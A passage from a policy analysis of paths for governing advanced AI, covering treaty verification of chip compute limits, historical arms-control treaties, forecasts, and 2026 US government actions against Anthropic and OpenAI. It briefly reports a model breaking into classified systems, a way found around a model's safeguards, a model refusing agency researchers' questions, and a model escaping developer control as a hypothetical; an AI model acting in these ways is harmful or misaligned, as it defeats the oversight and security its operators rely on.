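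The staff won that dispute because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI did most of a company's work, a threat to resign would be much less effective, whether the staff were defending a chief executive or trying to stop one. The board could still vote to dismiss the chief executive, but it would need somebody to cut off his access to the models. Anthropic's structure would be more reassuring if the trust had its own technical staff who could do that.

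### The forecast of democratic backsliding

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave, run in May and June 2026, of a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. To gauge the danger to democracy, the survey asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. The index already classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian.

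If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that the total will reach at least four and a 5% chance that it will reach five or more. Reaching four would mean that two of today's eight democracies had become authoritarian. "Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that such AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

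When the question set no condition on AI progress, the median expert expected the total to stay at about two. Rapid progress may not account for the whole 25%, because a forecaster can expect two authoritarian states and still see a fair chance of four.

The forecast also cannot show which path is safest for democracy, because it depends on an assumption about how fast AI improves, not about who builds it. The 25% is an average across worlds in which companies build AGI and worlds in which a government does, so the risk could be much higher on one path than the other. To compare them, the panel would have to answer the question separately for each path, assuming the same speed of progress. Even then, the index rates how countries are governed, so it might miss a company that had gained great power over an elected government.

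A treaty that slowed AI down could move the world out of the rapid scenario, so the forecast gives some indirect support to the treaty path. But the experts did not consider the powers that a government would need to enforce such a treaty at home and could also use against its opponents.

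## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

A government that held back its own AI companies under a treaty would want proof that other governments were doing the same. Finished models are easy to copy and hide, so most proposals have inspectors track the chips. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre.

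| What inspectors need to know | Method | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where new chips go | Chip registration at the factory, then tracking to a data centre | Feasible soon, but no international registry exists |
| Where a registered chip is now | Timed signals from servers at known places | Tested on Nvidia chips, not yet in wide use |
| Roughly what a declared data centre is doing | Visits, cameras and power meters | Available |
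| Exactly what its chips are computing | Traffic records, repeat runs and on-chip reporting | Research |
| Whether undeclared sites exist | Satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Available, but unreliable for small or well-hidden sites |

### Where the chips are

Each AI chip would get a registry entry at the factory, and inspectors would follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Chip production has several bottlenecks. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company is one, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that tracking new chips would work today, because governments could halt production at these few sites if tracking failed.

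A registry shows where a chip should be, and a timed signal can test whether it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Reuters, Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres.

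American law may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would make companies fit advanced chips sent abroad with location tracking or inventory monitoring. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add it to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now plans to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use tracking software.

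With these measures, Washington would know where American chips are. A treaty would also have to cover Chinese chips, and both governments would have to trust the records. Smuggling has already left gaps in those records. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office, which referred to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million.

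### What the chips are running

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 verification and control methods by how ready they are. Physical inspection is one of the few that governments could use immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also install their own cameras to check that nobody swaps or alters the chips.

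Power meters and network data give a rough idea of what work a data centre is doing. Software that reads these signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests involved cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise its work.

More exact methods would check a company's account of its own computing:

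1. The company declares each job and saves copies of the model during training.
2. Recording equipment takes a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the data centre.
3. Inspectors choose random parts of the job and run them again on a small cluster that both governments have checked.
4. They compare the results with the company's records, and confirm that the declared jobs account for all the computing power used.

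Random checks can catch a company that falsifies only a small share of its records. If 1% were false, inspectors who reran 300 randomly chosen parts of the recorded computation would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The equipment for such checks is less developed than the statistical method. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to fingerprint the data entering and leaving a cluster, but it does not address undeclared data centres.

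Chips could eventually report the computation they perform. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers those counters too easy to tamper with, since Nvidia designed them for finding faults. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began now, secure counters would reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034.

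IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. It expects an agreement reached today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. Either would be hard for the present US government to accept. In September, President Trump was asked about cooperation with China and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

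### Whether undeclared sites exist

Inspectors would have the most trouble with data centres they didn't know existed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for. These chips are not necessarily hidden, and a million of them in one place would need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

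The size of a training run greatly affects whether an agreement could be verified and enforced. The table compares the ban in MIRI's draft agreement, set at 10^24 operations, with the threshold in California's law, set at 10^26. It assumes that each H100-equivalent chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 | Can outsiders spot it? |
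|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 63 years | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years | Unlikely |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Very likely, though not certain |

Satellites work well for finding data centres with about 10,000 chips or more, since that many chips draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. One automatic classifier found every data centre above that size in its test images and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

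A limit of 10^26 would therefore be much easier to police than one of 10^24. Breaking the higher limit within a year would require a site that satellites can usually find, but 100 chips could break the lower one in eight months. By choosing the lower limit, MIRI gained a margin of safety but made cheating harder to detect.

People may notice a secret project that satellites miss, because somebody has to install the chips, pay for the electricity and run the experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, all of which governments could start fairly quickly. If each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 78% in one year and 95% over two. In practice the three would not be independent,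 because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens all of them.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Even with perfect inspection, a fixed limit on training compute would become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a training run at the limit could achieve after four years what would have taken 81 times as much compute at the start. To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the limit to 1/81 of its original level over those four years.

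A threefold improvement each year is a fairly cautious estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with the compute used to train them and reaches a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from one (no improvement) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at 16 to 60 for developers matching a capability someone else has already reached. This differs from the rate of progress at the frontier, but it may be more relevant to a small group trying to copy a banned model.

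The next table starts from MIRI's limit of 10^24. The last column shows how quickly 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site under MIRI's draft, would reach the reduced limit.

| Gain each year | Gain after four years | Limit needed to hold capability constant | Time for 16 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 times | 6 × 10^22 | 90 days |
| 3 times | 81 times | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |
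| 6 times | 1,296 times | 8 × 10^20 | 27 hours |

If training became six times more efficient each year, the allowance of 16 chips would soon be far too generous. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computing power could become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger from very small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000 times, but for training runs of 10^16 operations it may have been only about 20 times. A treaty could also slow further improvements, since MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training.

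Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the improvement may come from better training data. A ban on research into algorithms would not stop that. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

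### What earlier treaties suggest

Governments have tried to limit dangerous weapons with strict international control, with inspectors, and with almost no checks at all.

| Agreement | What made compliance visible | What made cheating costly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships were huge and took years to build | Rivals could start building again | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
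| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority would have controlled uranium and run the dangerous plants | Punishment that no country could veto | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Inspectors check declared nuclear material | Sanctions and loss of nuclear trade | Almost every country joined, and a few cheated or left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | Mainly damage to reputation | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

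The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers without any inspectors. A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide while it is being built. But the treaty limited the size of each cruiser and not the number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. If a treaty limited the computing power used to train AI, developers could likewise put more effort into algorithms, or let a finished model work longer on each problem.

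The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before it accepted controls. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. A halt to AI training could look just as unequal to China, since American companies would keep their better models.

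Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider access to undeclared sites, which inspectors verifying an AI agreement would need from the start.

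The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty would have to bind the two strongest AI powers before anyone else, which would be much harder politically.

Biological weapons research is the closest parallel to the research that MIRI wants to restrict. A laboratory can be small, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet other governments learned its scale largely from defectors, and Russia admitted only in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban on AI research without strong checks might fail in the same way, so an agreement would have to rely mainly on its ban on large training runs.

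### What would happen to a cheat

Inspectors will often find something odd that doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned, or governments could impose a partial penalty.

Scher and colleagues propose responding to a proven violation with sanctions, visa bans and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If nothing else works, they propose disrupting the offending project. Most countries cannot make their own chips, so cutting off their supply would hurt them badly. It would work slowly, though, because the violator would keep the chips it already has.

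Future chips might allow a faster response. Under one design Ansari describes, a chip whose licence was not renewed would fall to 1% of its normal performance. The technology still needs research, and few governments would want a foreign power to be able to switch off their data centres. Giving several governments joint control of the licences would reduce that fear, but one of them might then protect an ally.

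None of these measures would easily restrain the United States or China. The International Atomic Energy Agency refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto for atomic violations, but the Soviet Union would not accept that. Threats of force are even less credible between nuclear powers, as the debate over sabotage shows.

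If either of the two leading powers broke the agreement, the main penalty would probably be that the other resumed training. This could be a strong deterrent if inspectors found the violation within a few months, but after two years the cheat might have a decisive lead. Early detection therefore matters more for these two powers than for a smaller country, which others could still punish later.

### If a major power stays outside

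The effect of a country staying out of the agreement depends on whether it can make advanced chips. If the United States, China and the main chip-making countries agreed, they could cut off most other countries' supply of new chips. Scher and colleagues think such a coalition could bring the remaining developers into the agreement or suppress their work.

If China stayed out of an agreement, it could continue development using its existing chips and growing domestic production. Members could slow it down with export controls, but few governments would keep their own limits for long while China caught up.

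An agreement without the United States would be even weaker. The United States has the leading developers and great influence over the chip supply, so other countries would have little to threaten it with. It is also the country best placed to enforce a treaty, but for now it is unwilling to accept one.

### Is verification impossible, or feasible for now?

Nobody can prove that a country has no secret data centre. Nuclear inspectors cannot prove that it has no secret bomb programme either, but states have still found their work useful. A treaty needs to make discovery likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, and that threshold depends on how much a government expects to gain. If a government thought that superintelligence would let it dominate the world, it might accept a 90% chance of being caught, at least if it expected to finish before anyone could respond.

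Supporters have a good answer, because AI chips depend on few manufacturers. According to Belfield, each sensitive nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If governments tracked all new chips, a cheat could not add to its hidden stock, and inspectors would mainly have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

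That advantage may not last, because the bills now before Congress would further restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, giving it more reason to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect the supply to disperse in the next few years, but on-chip reporting could take until the 2030s. Over the five and a half years implied by the faster estimate, a threefold yearly gain would make a fixed limit about 420 times looser.

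The claim that verification is impossible is therefore too strong for a high limit on training. Inspectors could probably check compliance with one now if both governments let them in, although they could not rule out a well-hidden site. The claim is much more convincing for a limit as low as MIRI's, at least if a major power is determined to cheat. Governments that want to keep either limit possible have good reason to start registering chips before they agree on one, because inspectors may later have to find every unregistered chip sold in the meantime.

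## How development could move from one path to another

A country can move away from light regulation gradually, through decisions that nobody presents as a choice between paths. In 2026 the US government barred a leading AI company's products from defence contracts, set up secret reviews of new models, issued an order that took two models off the market for 19 days, and discussed owning part of a developer. It did all this without a new law from Congress.

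### What pushes a government to act

AI's military value has been the strongest pressure for change so far. Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, reports in Persuasion that General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Miotti thinks this led to Trump's June executive order. A government that sees a new weapon usually wants to have it and keep it from others, which leads more readily to state control than to a treaty.

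A serious incident could push governments toward state control or toward a treaty. If foreign agents stole a model, officials would want tighter security at home, but if a model escaped its developer's control, they would have more reason to seek a halt both at home and abroad. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a global catastrophe.

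Public pressure is less predictable. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* cites a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that AI was used appropriately. People who distrust both the companies and the government might support a treaty, or they might only oppose data centres near them.

Companies may also seek state involvement. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists computing power, energy support, chip access and defence contracts among what governments can offer. He thinks a company might find it cheaper to give up a little equity than to face punitive regulation or an antitrust case. The leading developers do not seem to need public money at present, though a fall in share prices could change that quickly. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market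 in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude").

The speed of AI progress affects which part of government acts. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimate that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months. At that rate, they grew about two and a half times between March, when the Pentagon decided to blacklist Anthropic, and September, when an appeals court ruled on the decision. A president can send a company a binding letter in an afternoon, while courts and Congress take months and treaties usually take years, so very fast progress favours actions the executive can take alone.

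### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then turned to procurement law.

Hegseth announced that no military supplier could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, which supplies computing power to both the company and the military. The formal decision of 3 March was narrower, barring Anthropic's products from the supply chain for Pentagon contracts under two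 laws that define a "supply-chain risk" differently.

On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in blacklisting Anthropic under a law that covers the risk of an "adversary" compromising a military system. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which it probably would not have done if it feared sabotage.

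The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's decision under this act by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and the judges accepted that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

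Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work.

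National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the ruling, the government could use the act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that wants defence work now has a reason to train models that refuse less. This gives the state some influence over how companies train their models, though it still has no authority to decide whether they do so.

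### Voluntary reviews before release

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also work with officials to choose those partners.

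The order binds government agencies, not companies. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. Tam is therefore right that the scheme is voluntary on paper. Conner calls it de facto licensing because of how officials have used it.

In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI released the model more widely about two weeks later. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks companies probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying. They had good reason to think so, since Anthropic's newest models were offline at the time.

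The administration finished the framework by early August but has not published it. CBS News reports that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and that neither companies nor officials have to publish the results or say whether a review took place.

According to leaks summarised in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the framework limits how a company's own employees can use a new model during the 30 days. If the leaks are accurate, the reviews restrict companies' internal work more than the public order suggests. The leaks also describe an exemption for open models, which is odd for a security measure because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

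### The export-control order of 12 June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

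Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous this was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the flaw enabled a cyberweapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaw as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor ones that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

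The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect immediately, with no public consultation. The rule cited in this one concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

There is also some doubt that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and that regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on many of its answers. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests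 that many lawmakers thought existing law was not enough.

A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the legal question open, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for releasing these models and future ones. The promise about future models may prove more important than the 19-day shutdown.

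### A government stake in OpenAI

Chen (2026) reported in early June that the US government might buy a stake in OpenAI (*The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). By July, the reported stake was 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Sam Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a public fund so that Americans would share in the industry's growth (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*).

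No deal has followed. Trump later said "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to the same article. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, about seven times what the government had committed to all its company stakes by February.

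A move to state control is less far-fetched than it once was. The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Past administrations usually took stakes during wars or financial crises, with the consent of Congress. The next Congress, under Democratic control, is likely to investigate.

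The rights attached to a government stake matter more than its size. The government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board. In U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A passive 5% stake in OpenAI would leave the company in charge of its models. But if the government had a golden share that let officials stop a training run, and a contract giving it its own copy of each model, the arrangement could come close to state control as IAPS defines it.

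### Which decisions passed to the state

| Intervention | Decision that passed to the state | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic | Whether contractors may use Claude in work for the Pentagon | One designation struck down, the other in force |
| Reviews before release | None formally, though officials influence the date of release and the first customers | In operation under secret rules |
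| Export-control order | Whether foreigners could use two models, and in practice whether anyone could | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Stake in OpenAI | None | No deal |

In these cases, the government gained power mainly over deployment, and mostly the power to block it. It never took over the decision to start or stop training. It also did not acquire a model to use as it liked, since the executive order provides for access under agreed limits on use and disclosure.

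An export order could still disrupt training indirectly. If a company had to bar its foreign employees from working with a model's weights, it might lose many of the researchers it needed to continue, including those who could fix the problem that worried the government. So officials may already have a crude way to slow a training run, although it would be a strange use of export law.

### Is private AI already being nationalised?

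Kalash argued in July that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun". He counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes as early forms of it, and sees similar changes abroad. India, for example, may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support.

Events since then fit his claim only partly. The export controls had already ended when he wrote. In September Trump chose self-regulation through the White House Accord and said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. But the appeals court had strengthened the Pentagon's position against Anthropic four days before the accord, and the secret reviews continued. The administration seems willing to leave most decisions to companies as long as it can intervene when it wants to.

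"Soft nationalisation" is a fair name for that arrangement, but Kalash's definition is too broad to show who controls AI, because a company that accepts a subsidy may still make all its own decisions. By the IAPS test, American AI is still private. The state's influence has not grown steadily, since its most drastic intervention lasted less than three weeks.

Public ownership could even weaken the state's control over safety. Kalash warns that a government with shares in an AI company may be reluctant to investigate it or make it pay for harm. He would put any stake in a separate fund with little or no voting power and let independent regulators enforce the rules. This would protect the regulators' independence, but the public would get money from the stake with little or no say over AGI.

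### Why the order of events matters

Light regulation could lead to a national project, a halt, or both, in either order. MIRI worries more that a halt would lead to authoritarian rule if it followed a national project than if it came first.

A halt tends to preserve whatever lead exists when it begins. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, roughly the lead that Scher and colleagues assume. If both countries stopped now, either could threaten to resume work if the other abused the agreement. But if an American project first spent a year doing research at ten times today's speed while China continued at its present pace, the lead would grow to nine and a half years of progress at today's rate. If the halt began then, China would be promising not to close that gap, and its threat to resume work would give it little leverage. The United States could largely dictate who inspected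 whom and when the halt ended.

The same sequence would be dangerous inside the United States, because the officials who had run the project would hold its models and also have the powers needed to enforce a ban on everyone else. A government could create the same danger without building the models itself, by letting a private company gain the lead and taking it over just before the halt.

Someone who favours a national project might reply that a dominant country could impose a halt on states that would never agree to one. That is a real advantage if the country can be trusted to use its power only for this purpose and can control its own AI, but MIRI doubts both.

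The safer order may be the less likely one. Governments will probably find it easiest to agree on a halt after AI has frightened them, and by then one country may be far ahead. The export controls and defence procurement that Washington used in 2026 do not help much with this, because they are designed to preserve an advantage over rivals. An agreement between near-equals would need other tools, which governments would have to start building before they were sure they wanted a halt.

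### Preparing for more than one path

Fist, Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) want the United States to make such preparations, although they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They focus on the automation of AI research, which might speed up progress with little warning.

Under their version of "pacing", the government would first specify thresholds at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would then get incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. For example, it might use its chips to test its current model or serve more customers instead of training a successor. This is much milder than MIRI's halt, and companies would remain in charge of development.

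The 23 recommendations span seven areas. Each should target only AI work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth adopting even if the feared risks never appear. None should penalise cautious laboratories and countries or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Four of the ideas bear most directly on the choice between paths:

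- **Transparency.** Companies would voluntarily publish more about how AI is progressing and how much of their research it does. Congress would require disclosure only on narrower subjects, such as risk management and serious incidents, and would protect whistleblowers.
- **State capacity.** The government would become better able to understand automated AI research and respond to it.
- **Verification.** Public support would speed up the technology that countries need to check an agreement when they do not trust each other.
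- **Thresholds.** Officials and companies would know in advance what should trigger a change of pace.

Transparency would help a country on any path, and so would knowledgeable officials, who could enforce light rules, run a national project or negotiate a treaty. Verification research mainly helps to keep a treaty possible. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. This is in tension with MIRI's argument about order. A few extra months of lead might allow some caution, but a very large lead would make a later halt more dangerous and less acceptable to China.

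Such preparation makes intervention easier because officials already have inspectors, thresholds and regular reports from companies, and agencies with new powers may look for reasons to use them. De Mooy raises a related worry about the secret reviews, that a process based on White House discretion "will harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. People who want companies left alone could reasonably oppose even modest preparation for these reasons, while people who want a halt could fear that a national project would end up using the new expertise.

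But doing nothing would also favour one path, state control. In June, a government without a proper procedure used an old export rule, gave Anthropic no written details of its security concern, and disrupted customers who had nothing to do with the problem. In the next emergency it would probably use the same kind of power, which belongs to the executive and works best against a single company.

De Mooy accepts reviews in principle but wants them to have published thresholds, deadlines and clear outcomes. She points out that export rules have long stated which encryption and computer hardware they cover, while the government has kept its own assessments secret. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Congress could reduce the risk that such a law leads to permanent state control by giving the new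 powers an expiry date, as it already does with most of the Defense Production Act.

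## What forecasters expect

Governments have limited time and money to prepare, so the likelihood of each path matters. Forecasters have mostly answered narrower questions, such as whether a government project will build the first AGI or whether the United States and China will join a treaty. Their answers vary widely, partly because they answered different questions.

### The IAPS workshop

The most careful estimate of state control comes from a three-hour online workshop that IAPS held in 2025. Six professional forecasters took part, along with five experts on US AI policy whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. IAPS asked them to assume that an American developer builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a US-led project builds and acquires it.

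*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the procedure, a version of the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"):

1. Each participant made a private forecast and wrote down the reasons for it.
2. Participants saw everyone else's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, then looked at data on past innovations.
3. They discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts.
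4. IAPS averaged the results without asking anyone to agree.

The average was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, but the groups were so small that one or two people with strong opinions could account for the gap.

Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average it ran from 11% to 61%, so they thought such a forecaster might consider a state-led project either unlikely or more likely than not. Discussion did little to settle the question, as participants' first forecasts predicted about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

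The 34% divides among the five forms of state-led project as follows:

| Form | Chance |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single willing contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation midway through the project | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project. National security would be the main reason to start one, and Congress funds defence generously. But the Department of Energy has more high-performance computing and more experience running laboratories with private partners.

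Fear of China was the main reason for expecting state control. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than lead, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before officials had organised a project. Three expected the government to acquire the system only after a company had finished it, which would not count as state control. One doubted that officials would even notice AIR-10, because faster AI research is less dramatic than a new weapon. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 makes that doubt look weaker.

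### What past innovations suggest

IAPS gave participants data on 35 American innovations, in five categories that each resemble AIR-10 in some way.

| Category | Share that US-led projects developed | Resemblance to AIR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | Frontier AI is very expensive |
| Ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build | 63% | It is a difficult, deliberate goal |
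| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | It would interest companies and armies |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It would affect many industries |
| Earlier AI breakthroughs | 23% | It belongs to the same field |

An IAPS tool that combines these categories gives a 59% chance of a US-led project if all five count equally, with a range from 21% to 88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but the group's final forecast was still far below 59%.

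They had good reason to. Governments paid for many past megaprojects because few companies could, but in AI more companies can now fund projects of that size. 0.1% of American GDP is now roughly $30 billion, and Anthropic raised more than twice that on the stock market in November. The figure for earlier AI breakthroughs is probably the better guide, though it comes from a period when AI mattered much less to armies.

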